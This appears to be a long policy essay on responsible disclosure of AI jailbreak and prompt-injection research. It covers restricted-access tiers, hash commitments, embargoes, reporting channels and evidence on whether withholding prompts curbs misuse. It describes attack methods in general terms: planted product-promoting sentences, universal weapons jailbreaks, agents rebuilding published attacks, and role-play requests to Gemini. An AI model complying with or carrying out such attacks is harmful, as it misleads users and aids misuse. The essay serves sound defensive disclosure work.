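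The same weakness affects every paper whose authors offer files "on request" and name no gatekeeper, as some of the recent jailbreak papers do. The author decides alone, without criteria or a deadline, and can wrongly refuse or wrongly grant a request. An author has a reason to put off a critic who wants to check the result, and few ways to recognise an impostor with a plausible email address. When the author changes jobs or loses interest, the tier closes by default.

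Navaie puts most of the effort into the decision to restrict. A committee of at least three people would make it: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an external expert in the subject. They would answer five questions:

- Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale?
- How plausible is the misuse, and how much harm would it do?
- Could redaction, aggregation or controlled access reduce the risk?
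- Which level of the ladder applies?
- When, or after what event, will the committee look again?

The members would sign a public log entry listing the categories of withheld material. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a second committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would hear the challenge. This would make it much harder for authors to cite safety to hide weak results. The code is much weaker on vetting, since Navaie does not explain how anyone would judge the outsiders who apply for access at L2. It is also still a proposal, and Navaie plans trials before anyone treats it as proven.

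The committee is probably too much for lower-risk findings. A student who wants to black out a dozen prompts will not convene three people and keep minutes. If that were required, many authors would publish everything, or leave the file out without mentioning it, as may have happened with 23 of the 54 hacking-agent papers. The five questions are still worth keeping, and an author could answer them in a paragraph and ask one colleague from outside the team to sign it.

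### Proving what a restricted file contained

Readers who cannot see the restricted files have to trust that the files exist and that nobody will alter them before an auditor sees them. A cryptographic commitment makes some of that trust unnecessary.

It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share a string. The team runs the hash function H on its archive *m*, publishes the resulting string H(*m*) with its paper, and keeps *m* private. A year later, it gives *m* to an auditor, who runs the same function. If the result matches the published string, the archive is the one the team had on the day of publication.

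The published string should also reveal nothing about the archive. A plain hash is usually enough for a large collection of transcripts, but it may not be for one short prompt, because an attacker can hash thousands of guesses and check for a match. The team can prevent this by adding a long random number, *r*, and publishing H(*r*, *m*) instead, since guessing is infeasible without *r*. The team keeps *r* with the files and later hands over both.

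Suppose one of the shops insists that its assistant never recommended the teapot. With a commitment, the team can prove that its logs have not changed since the paper came out, but not that they were genuine or complete to begin with. The team could have invented the results or deleted failed attempts before hashing the logs. To check, an auditor would have to repeat the experiment or compare the logs with the shop's own records.

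A dishonest team could also prepare several versions of its archive, hash each one and later present whichever version suited it. Printing a single hash in the paper prevents this, because every reader then knows which version counts.

Schwarz offers to give reviewers and affected companies a commitment string for the restricted archive. They can already obtain the archive, and the string lets each of them confirm that everyone received the same unaltered files. Other readers benefit only if the string is public. Publishing it takes one line and carries almost no risk, so there is little reason to restrict it.

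Navaie proposes that authors publish a list with a separate hash for each important file. An auditor could then check one log without receiving the whole archive, which is useful when only part of it is dangerous. Maple and colleagues recommend related measures, including timestamped submissions and secure evidence repositories, to help settle disputes and let researchers prove they found something first.

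### When restricted material becomes public

A restriction without an end date tends to last because the people who could lift it gain little by doing so. The author has moved on to other work, and the gatekeeper avoids blame by leaving the restriction in place. The people who would benefit from access may not know what is being withheld.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing a specific vulnerability more widely after a patch, or after a set time such as twelve months. This is straightforward for a hosted chatbot, but an attack on an open-weight model will still work on downloaded copies a year later. The attack may matter less by then if most users have moved to newer models, but someone has to check, and setting a date is still useful because it forces them to.

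Navaie requires every restriction to have a review date or a condition for review, and says the committee should not approve a restriction that lacks both. Once the review date has passed, outsiders can object to the restriction simply because it is still in force. The IBBIS programme includes provisions for declassifying material "when risks subside", but Microsoft's account gives no timetable and doesn't identify who would decide that they have. Schwarz describes the two sets of files but gives no date for opening the restricted one.

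If the date arrives and nobody has acted, the material from a higher-risk finding should stay closed until someone has reviewed it, since an overdue review does much less harm than a mistaken release. The files from a lower-risk finding should open by default, because restricting them was only a modest precaution and forgotten files help no one. The teapot sentences could become public when the shops have blocked them or after twelve months, whichever comes first, unless a named person objects in writing.

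Material released to a wide audience is nearly impossible to restrict again, which favours starting with a narrow audience and widening it, provided the scheme has a working rule for widening.

### Leaks

Every restricted tier depends on the security of the computers that hold it. For example, on January 16, 2026, an attacker broke into HotCRP, a website through which authors submit papers to conferences. Kohler (2026), in *Security notice 202601*, reported that the attacker downloaded the papers and attachments of about 500 submissions to ACM CCS 2026 before being stopped. The flaw let any author download other authors' documents, but not choose which submission they came from. The attacker could not see the names of authors or reviewers, or any reviews.

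Kohler traced the flaw to a code change from the previous October. On the day of the breach, researchers at EPFL in Switzerland reported a second, more serious flaw in the same software. This flaw dated from April 2024 and could have let an attacker run programs on the server. Kohler fixed both and found no sign of bulk downloads from other conferences.

According to ACM CCS (2026), the breach happened before the chairs had assigned any papers to reviewers. The conference's confidentiality rules for reviewers therefore gave no protection. The chairs kept a timestamped copy of the stolen material so that authors can cite it if they later suspect someone of taking their ideas.

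Neither Kohler nor ACM CCS described what was in the files. CCS is a leading security conference that receives many papers about attacks and asks authors to give reviewers their artifacts where possible, so some of the files could easily have contained unpublished code or prompts. There is no public evidence that any did, or that anyone has used them.

Review systems can leak personal information as well as files. The organisers of ACL and EACL 2026, two conferences on language processing, reported that a bug in the peer-review system OpenReview had allowed unauthorised access to information about authors, reviewers and area chairs. Gatekeepers of vetted-access schemes, such as IBBIS, hold similar information, including each applicant's name, employer and purpose. A thief could use that list to choose targets who have copies of the restricted files.

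Authors can limit the damage from a leak by making fewer copies. They can leave working prompts out of the submission system and let reviewers read them on a separate server that records each visit, or they can submit a redacted version, which ACM CCS accepts. Each approved reader adds another way for the files to leak, so access should end when the reader has finished the work.

A leak of a lower-risk finding does limited harm, because an ordinary paper would have published the same material from the start. But open publication lets attackers and defenders read the prompts at the same time, whereas after a theft the attacker may be the only outsider who has them. If restricted prompts leak, the authors should therefore tell the affected developers at once and treat the prompts as public.

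## Notifying developers and the delay before publication

Tiered disclosure limits who sees each part of a finding, and an embargo delays publication. Authors can use either without the other. The teapot team could warn the three shops, wait two months and then publish everything, including the sentences that worked. It could also publish the day it finishes, without warning anyone, but keep those sentences private.

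A delay helps only if somebody uses the time, usually to build a fix. The developer has to receive the report, be able to act on it, and decide that doing so is worth the effort. With a lower-risk finding, any of these conditions may not be met.

### Notice periods for evaluators

Transluce's 60-day limit for security vulnerabilities in public systems starts when it notifies the developer. Transluce will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. If Transluce thinks the flaw affects other systems, it may tell their developers too.

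Transluce has no set notice period for behavioral flaws and may give no notice at all. Most lower-risk jailbreaks would probably come under this rule.

Transluce may also skip the notice if a developer has a record of retaliating against researchers, or has no reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbor (a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith). This gives developers a small incentive to make that promise, since those that refuse may lose their early warning.

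The wait can also be longer when Transluce tests a system under privileged access, because the contract may include a non-disclosure agreement that overrides the 60 days. In that case, Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of its policy as far as the contract allows.

MLCommons gives developers notice partly for fairness. When it announced its benchmarking policy, it said it wanted to give developers a practice test and notice that their systems would be included, without letting the results go out of date. Maple and colleagues explain that the eight models in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark were all open-weight, so their developers could decline publication only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

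### Where researchers can send a jailbreak

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay outsiders for reports through bug bounties that cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply and sign an NDA. OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

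Anthropic's terms are as strict as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one the company has fixed, or information about the models they tested. Anthropic may publish the data they submit.

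A lower-risk finding wouldn't qualify for this bounty, but the NDA could still cover it. Participants get free access to a model for authorised testing, and someone looking for a dangerous jailbreak may well come across a harmless one. Before signing, researchers who hope to write a paper should settle what they can publish.

Anthropic has a more open channel for cybersecurity. It announced a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform that manages bug reports for companies. The programme doesn't pay for reports, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say anyone can submit one without an NDA, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. They attribute this openness to US government pressure after the Fable 5 suspension. That is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence of Anthropic's motives.

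Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that researchers outside the bounties have "nowhere to safely disclose" a jailbreak related to these weapons. However, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's general bounty puts jailbreaks out of scope but gives an email address for reporting them. The larger gap is the lack of a clear statement of what will happen to the report and whether the sender has legal protection.

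According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. SpaceXAI directs jailbreak reports to the safety address that sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply. Google relies on reporting tools inside its products because, it says, fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools. One, a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", produced no acknowledgement. The other, a form for reporting unlawful content, did not guarantee action. Both were designed for complaints about a particular response and offered no way to describe the method that produced it.

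### What 264 companies accept

The broadest evidence on reporting channels comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a paper in the USENIX Security 2026 programme. The researchers took 264 AI companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines.

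No reporting channel was found at 96 companies (36%). Another 40% ran a bounty program, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 8% gave only a contact address or something similar. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Among model developers, only 8% had no channel and about half mentioned AI.

Piao and colleagues then counted which kinds of AI problem the policies accept or exclude:

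| Kind of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a private model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept reports of familiar security failures, such as a stranger reading a customer's data, but are much less willing to accept reports about what a model writes. The teapot team would therefore do better to report that outsiders can control what a shop's assistant tells customers than to report that the assistant praised a teapot.

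Eight companies excluded problems with no demonstrable impact, which was the most common reason for exclusion. Seven excluded expected behaviour, five excluded problems that testers could not reproduce reliably, and four cited low risk. These reasons apply especially to lower-risk findings, so companies are less likely to accept reports of milder jailbreaks, even though milder jailbreaks are easier to publish safely.

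Piao and colleagues quote two further reasons from Google, that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. The first reason applies to the insult prompt, since the user asked for a rude character, but not to weapons instructions, which endanger other people, or to the teapot attack, where the shopper never sees the planted sentence. As for the second, a company can still block a particular prompt even if it can't prevent all jailbreaks. OpenAI similarly told researchers that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", though it offered another channel for reporting them.

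Google and Meta are nevertheless among the nine companies that Piao and colleagues call "active supporters" of AI vulnerability reports. This is consistent with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's criticism, because a company can welcome reports of stolen data or model extraction but exclude jailbreaks.

The study measured written policies, not how often companies read or act on reports. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection, although its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities. Only eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks. The data end in August 2025, before Anthropic opened its cyber channel. Even so, an author with a mild jailbreak will often find no channel for reporting it, or one that excludes it.

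Even when a reporting channel exists, researchers may not know which company should get the report. A shop's assistant often runs on another company's model, and the shop may not say whose. Piao and colleagues recommend that such businesses either forward reports to the model's developer or name the developer and link to its policy. Until they do, the teapot team could warn all three shops without the developer receiving the report.

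### Legal protection for researchers

Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbor in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. Even where a safe harbor exists, its coverage can be uncertain. Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over good-faith research that follows its Responsible Disclosure Policy, but the policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". In the same document, Anthropic invites people to email it jailbreaks. A researcher who does so cannot be sure that the promise covers the testing behind the report, and Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith.

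*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten measures, four of them already law, in seven US states. None creates an offence for researchers or a safe harbor for authorised, good-faith security research that uses an advanced model. The review mainly covered people who use AI to test other systems, so it is little help in judging the legal position of someone who jailbreaks the model itself.

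Legal worries are a weak reason to skip notification if the authors plan to publish anyway. The paper will name them and describe their tests, so an email to the developer usually reveals little that the company couldn't learn a few weeks later. Legal worries are more reasonable if the email has to include dangerous outputs that the authors would never publish.

### Whether to notify and how long to wait

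Waiting makes little sense if the developer has already ruled the finding out of scope, because the flaw stays unfixed and the product's users go without a warning in the meantime. Waiting 60 days for every mild jailbreak would delay a great deal of research and protect users very little.

Notifying developers does not guarantee a quick fix, even in ordinary software, where flaws can normally be fixed. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had told the maintainers of open-source programs about 5,087 flaws found by its Claude models (Anthropic, 2026). The maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports (71%), but Anthropic knew of fixes for only 629 flaws (12%). Maintainers may need more time for recent reports, and the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an outside check may include false alarms. A small team sending one careful report might get a better response.

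The case for notifying anyway is that an email takes very little effort and doesn't oblige the authors to wait. Even if they send it on the day they publish, the developer can use the exact prompts to block the attack. The developer may also know something that changes the risk judgement. A company that receives the insult prompt, for example, can test it against dangerous requests that the authors were unwilling or forbidden to try, and warn them about posting the exact wording. Such a warning is most useful before publication, which is a good argument for a short wait.

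Authors may also need to notify developers for other reasons. IEEE S&P requires it for vulnerabilities in deployed systems. Because attack papers rarely mention notification, it would help if a paper recorded when its authors contacted the developer and what reply they got. Knowing that a developer did not reply is also useful to the next team.

Authors who notify a developer risk making an open-ended promise to wait. Anthropic's general bounty rules support researchers' right to publish but ask them not to reveal a vulnerability until they have written confirmation from the company. The rules set no deadline for that confirmation. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and it is unclear whether the request still applies to them, so an author who emails one should ask whether it does or state a publication date at the outset.

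A delay of two to four weeks seems a reasonable default for a lower-risk finding in a hosted model. Researchers could extend it if the developer is working on a fix, and publish sooner if the developer declines to act. A delay is less useful for a downloaded model. Researchers who withhold the prompts indefinitely have much less reason to delay the rest of the paper, because the operational detail stays private whenever they publish.

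### Shorter embargoes in software

Software security is moving towards shorter delays before publication. Researchers have typically given companies 90 days to fix a flaw, according to Tech Brew, and Anthropic has used the same deadline for flaws that Claude finds in other people's software. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* reduces the target to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for all others. If a patch comes out earlier, Anthropic aims to share details then.

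Suppose Anthropic reports a high-severity flaw on January 4, 2027. If nobody fixes it, Anthropic would aim to share details on February 3. Maintainers who are making progress could ask for another 14 days, until February 17. If they release a patch on January 14, the flaw can become public that day, but Anthropic would generally hold back the full technical details until February 13 to give users time to install it. This staggered release combines the two mechanisms, since the public learns about the flaw before it gets the full details.

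Under the policy, if maintainers do not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it still publishes when the disclosure period ends. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the target is seven days, with a possible seven-day extension.

Anthropic refers to the speed and scale of AI-driven discovery but does not explain how it chose 30 days. It probably reasoned that attackers can use similar tools to find the same flaws, so keeping a flaw secret protects people for less time than it used to. But shorter deadlines put more pressure on maintainers, many of whom already have more reports than they can handle. Anthropic says it tries to agree on a manageable pace with each project before sending large batches of reports.

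These terms do not apply to jailbreaks of Claude, but they are a useful comparison:

| Situation | Wait before publication | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce finds a security vulnerability | Generally up to 60 days after notice | Agreement with the developer, or an exception in the policy |
| Transluce finds a behavioral flaw | No set period | Transluce's judgement in each case |
| Anthropic finds a flaw in others' software, from 2027 | 30 or 45 days, depending on severity | A patch, an extension or active exploitation |
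| An outsider reports a flaw under Anthropic's general bounty | Until Anthropic confirms in writing | No stated deadline |
| A participant reports a jailbreak to Anthropic's biology bounty | Indefinite | Anthropic's consent |

Anthropic gives itself a deadline when it finds flaws in other people's systems, but sets none when outsiders find flaws in its own. There may be good reasons to keep a biological jailbreak secret for longer than a software bug, but they don't apply to mild jailbreaks. It would be hard to justify keeping a prompt that makes a model produce insults secret for longer than a critical flaw in widely used software.

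A long embargo also carries the risk that another team will publish first. One way to protect credit is to publish a hash of each finding, as Anthropic does in its public ledger, sometimes before the maintainer knows about the flaw. Anthropic reveals the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure period ends. The ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared, so an academic team that wants firm proof of priority should post its hash somewhere with an independent timestamp.

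### Proposals for better reporting channels

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower NDAs that would let researchers describe their work in general terms and inform governments and any other developer whose model has the same weakness. The current wording leaves it unclear whether someone who reports a universal jailbreak to one company may warn another.

In May 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had loosened the confidentiality rules of its Glasswing programme. It had required partners to keep their findings within the programme, but the new terms let them share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible-disclosure standards. The findings were software flaws, which are easier to patch than jailbreaks, but the change shows that a developer can relax confidentiality while a programme is running.

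The independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would handle notification as well as grading. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, after an identity check. The clearinghouse would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time and set a limited embargo. It would then help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund supported by the developers, and release statistics on how long each company takes to fix its models.

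Some channels for sharing and reporting flaws already exist. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can share information through an agreement brokered by the Frontier Model Forum, although outsiders cannot see how much they use it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) called for better coordination of flaw reports from third parties. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports directly into the coordination process at CERT/CC, which has long handled software flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI as an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to take part.

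A central channel would spare authors from finding the right address at dozens of companies, but it might help less with getting mild findings reviewed. Anthropic says that human review is what limits how many software flaws it can report, and a clearinghouse with a few specialists would reasonably review jailbreaks that help with weapons before ones that make a chatbot rude. Lower-risk reports therefore need an embargo that expires automatically, even if nobody has read the report. Publishing repair times would also help authors see whether a developer tends to use the delay it asks for.

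## Whether withholding detail prevents misuse

Embargoes end, but authors who withhold their prompts may keep them private for years. The security argument for withholding detail is that some attackers will never get it, or will get it too late to use it. Theorists have worked out when that should happen, and recent experiments show how quickly AI agents can rebuild a method from its description. There is much less evidence on whether attackers use academic papers about AI security.

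### What publication gives each side

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing research increases the harm from misuse and when it reduces it. The paper followed the argument over GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in stages as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University had built and released their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. Both sides took their ideas from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those ideas fitted AI, and proposed questions that could be asked about any field.

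Publication does little extra harm if attackers would get the knowledge anyway, either by discovering the method themselves or by learning it from other attackers. It also does little harm if they cannot use what they read. They have to notice the paper, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, which may be nothing or may take a large investment. Defensive research can also help attackers, since someone who knows how a detector works can try to evade it.

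Defenders, too, gain only from knowledge that they lack and can use. How much they gain also depends on how many more people will look for a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard the solution is to spread. The owner of a website can fix it for every visitor by changing the code. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal.

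Publication most helps attackers who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall in this zone depends on what is published. A new insight most helps skilled attackers who would otherwise have narrowly missed it, while code most helps less skilled ones, because an expert can write the program from the paper.

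The answers to these questions usually favor disclosing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw unaided, so secrecy prevents less misuse.

Shevlane and Dafoe saw no reason to assume the same of AI, because AI misuse often exploits how people deal with each other. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software patch cannot stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Detectors may not work, because attackers can train their systems to evade them. Large technology companies would have to build many of the defences, but they are also the most likely to have had the insight already, so they may learn little from a paper. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication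 would be bad for security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. They left out the other benefits of open science, which could still justify publishing.

Their examples mostly concern AI used as a weapon, such as programs that write fake news. The comparison with software can fit better when the AI system is itself the target. A jailbreak that a company can block on its own servers resembles a software flaw, while a flaw in an open-weight model is closer to the master key case. The warning against copying software practice therefore applies to some AI findings much more than to others.

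### A rough test for withholding

The framework boils down to an inequality. Withholding a piece of operational detail pays when

(1 − r) × u × H > C

- r is the chance that attackers get the detail anyway.
- u is the added chance of successful misuse if they have it.
- H is the harm that successful misuse would do.
- C is the defensive and scientific value that withholding destroys.

The term 1 − r is needed because withholding detail makes a difference only when attackers would not have obtained it another way. The numbers in this example are invented. The weapons jailbreak is the universal one that worked on three hosted chatbots and an open-weight model.

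| | Teapot sentences | Weapons jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| u | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| H | $20,000 | $1 billion |
| Expected harm prevented, (1 − r) × u × H | $200 | $50,000 |
| C | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Does withholding pay? | No | Yes |

The difference between the two findings comes from H. If the weapons jailbreak could do only $20,000 of damage, withholding its prompts would prevent $1 of expected harm.

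For the teapot, r doesn't matter. Even if attackers had no other way to get the sentences, withholding them would prevent only $1,000 of harm at a cost of $2,000. For the weapons jailbreak, r can reverse the answer, because withholding costs more than it prevents once r passes 0.8. So can a smaller u. If u is one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the expected harm prevented falls to $5,000. Nobody can tell those two chances apart in practice, so the inequality can't settle an argument about a catastrophic finding. It is more useful for lower-risk findings, where u × H is often smaller than C and researchers don't need to estimate r.

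Authors can apply the test to each layer separately. *FORGE* (2026) describes how planted documents can mislead AI agents that do research online. It explains the attack strategies on the grounds that people building countermeasures need to know what they are defending against. It also releases evaluation code and a defence, but withholds the optimised documents and the scripts that generate them. This split is sensible because the scripts would save an attacker the most work, while a defender can learn a good deal from the rest.

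Under tiered disclosure, withholding details hinders research less because vetted researchers still get the files, but each extra reader slightly raises the chance that the details reach attackers. That chance also grows with time, which matters most for open-weight models because their details have to stay secret longest.

It is also unclear what should count towards r. Researchers often say that another team will soon publish the same finding, or that their paper adds little to what is already published. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude both considerations, because if every team reasoned this way, everyone would publish. They want researchers to ask themselves which decision they would like the whole field to adopt. That rule works well for a rival's unpublished paper but is too strict for material that is already public, because withholding another copy of a prompt that has been on a public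 forum for two years protects no one.

### Whether attackers would get the detail anyway

People outside universities have been inventing jailbreaks since the early days of chatbots. *Do Anything Now* (2023) counted 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online from 803 accounts. One website let visitors vote on which prompts worked best against ChatGPT.

Researchers have since assembled much larger collections. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) released JailbreakDB, which contains 445,752 pairs of system and user prompts from 48 sources. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) lists another collection of 262,000 items and adds 114,000 of its own. These totals exaggerate the variety of attacks. The 114,000 items come from applying 912 strategies to 125 requests, so they give an attacker hundreds of different techniques to choose from.

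Old attacks also succeed much less often against newer models. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 published attacks on ten models. On average, the attacks succeeded 78.8% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, 29.5% against GPT-5.1 and 9.1% against GPT-OSS 120B. But one attack worked on GPT-5.1 94% of the time, and another worked on GPT-OSS 120B 82% of the time, so someone willing to try all 30 would have succeeded against either model.

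For each of the 30 attacks, Fang and colleagues gave the paper to a group of AI agents, which wrote a working version in 28 minutes on average. For 22 attacks, the agents could also consult the original code. The other eight had no usable public code, so the agents worked from the paper's text alone. Those eight rebuilt attacks succeeded 85.6% of the time on average, compared with 90.0% in the original papers.

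A direct comparison suggests that withholding code has some effect. For five attacks, Fang and colleagues had the agents work once with the code and once without it:

| Version of the five attacks | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt from the paper's text | 66.5% |
| Rebuilt from the text and the code | 86.3% |
| Reported in the original papers | 77.0% |

The code added about five percentage points for two of the simpler attacks and nearly 49 for the attack that depended on it most. It helped most with attacks that had many supporting components, where the papers left small choices unexplained. Fang and colleagues chose some of the five attacks because their reproductions had exceeded the original results by the widest margins, so the average may overstate what code usually adds.

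This is strong evidence that withholding only the code gives weak protection. It is weaker evidence about tiered disclosure, because many of the papers printed their prompt templates and the agents copied them word for word. A paper that described only the general mechanism would have given the agents much less to use. The attacks had also been public for months or years, so the agents' models may have been trained on some of the code. But those models dated from late 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

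*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in biology, comes closer to testing whether a bare description is enough to rebuild a tool. Coding agents tried to rebuild selected functions of three AI tools used in biological research. They had no internet access, but received training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the full paper describing each tool or just its abstract.

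One tool designs molecules, and its developers have never released the code. All four agents matched it on the chosen measure, the share of designs that were valid molecules, and they did as well with the abstract as with the full paper. For ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences, the best agent averaged 101% of the original's score from the abstract and 109.5% from the paper. No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three, and one scored well only by submitting a lookup table of known protein structures. Attempts cost an average of about $13 for the molecule tool and $19 for ProteinMPNN.

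These results should be discounted somewhat because each test covered one narrow function, the top score on the molecule measure was easy to reach, and the agents may have remembered parts of the two open-source tools. An attacker would also have to find the training data. However, the agents cannot have recalled published code for the molecule tool, because none had been published.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that developers may need to be more careful about what they say publicly. The same result could also be a reason to stop withholding code, because an abstract gives away so much. Both readings are reasonable, and which one applies depends on H. It may be worth describing less about a dangerous biological tool, but a vaguer paper on the teapot attack would mostly frustrate the shops.

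Attackers may not need to rebuild a particular method if they can find or buy an equivalent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them turned up tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how people use online posts to influence which sources AI search engines cite, a close relative of the teapot attack. The paper reports that companies already sell this as a service and gives that as one reason for publishing, but it withholds its content-generating templates. By its account, a determined manipulator can buy the know-how, so withholding the templates stops only people who wouldn't pay for it. That benefit is small, but the harm to other researchers is probably small too, because they may still get aggregate data to check.

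This suggests that r is high for a simple jailbreak described in full, at least among people who can run a coding agent. It is lower for a complicated attack whose paper leaves out the prompts, but nobody has measured how much lower.

### What real attackers use

Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, reports on prompt logs that Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected from the machines of malicious AI users. Most of the time the attacker simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated jailbreaks. When one model refused, its user switched to an uncensored version, which complied. Once attackers had a compliant model, their results depended heavily on skill. Novices produced malicious programs that technically worked but did little, and they could not improve them, while experts got complex and capable tools.

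Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes state-linked hackers using similar methods. Some of them got help from Google's Gemini by telling it to act as a security expert, which is a very simple jailbreak.

These observations suggest that u is low for academic jailbreaks, because an elaborate method adds little when a plain request works. But u may rise if better safeguards block the simple tricks, since the published methods that still work will then be more valuable to attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offers weak evidence that safeguards have this effect. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one of its cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved the more heavily safeguarded Fable or Mythos models. However, Fable 5 had been out for only part of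 that period.

Attackers read published material about ordinary software flaws. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the hacking group APT45 sent thousands of prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test published demonstrations of how to exploit them. Other hackers experimented with an archive of more than 85,000 real cases that a Chinese bug-bounty platform gathered between 2010 and 2016. Anthropic found that one criminal group appeared to scrape bug-bounty submissions for information about its targets. Such attackers may well read AI papers too.

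Attackers also use ready-made tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a suspected Chinese state-linked hacker deploy two hacking-agent frameworks against a Japanese technology company. Anthropic describes publicly downloadable frameworks that reproduce much of the machinery behind a state-sponsored campaign it documented in 2025. It concludes that individuals can now run multi-victim attacks that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. This is the best available evidence for withholding finished tools, and it matters for research on autonomous hacking agents, where many authors released their code. But Anthropic does not say that any of the attackers used code from an academic paper.

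A Russian espionage group that used Claude throughout its work stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. This shows how large the harm, H, can be for hacking, but it has little bearing on a prompt that makes a chatbot rude.

Google came closest to checking whether attackers had adopted published AI attacks. Its researchers searched for prompt injections in a repository that takes in two to three billion public web pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. They found a few attempts to steal data, most of them crude. They did not find significant numbers of the data-stealing prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet "productionized this research at scale".

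That result is reassuring for anyone who publishes prompts, but the search covered mainly static pages such as blogs and forums and left out social media. A criminal who wants one company's data is more likely to plant instructions in an email or a shared document, which a web crawler would never reach.

There appears to be no documented case of investigators tracing misuse to an academic paper on AI security, and no study seems to have compared misuse after full and partial publication. The lack of cases is weak evidence that publication is safe, because investigators learn mostly about attackers who get caught or leave their logs behind, and a careful attacker who reads the literature is less likely to do either. An attacker who borrows an idea from a paper can also reword the prompt, which removes the obvious link to the paper.

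Developers could measure this much better because they have the usage logs. A company could search its logs for distinctive phrases from published jailbreaks and count how often they appear in the months before and after each paper. Comparing papers that printed their prompts with papers that didn't would give a first estimate of how effective withholding is. The search would miss careful attackers, but it would easily detect casual copying, which is what withholding prompts should prevent.

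### Security through obscurity

"Security through obscurity" means relying on attackers' ignorance of how a system works, and security specialists usually use the phrase as a criticism. The researchers who built Grover, a fake-news generator released in 2019, used this criticism to justify publishing their work.

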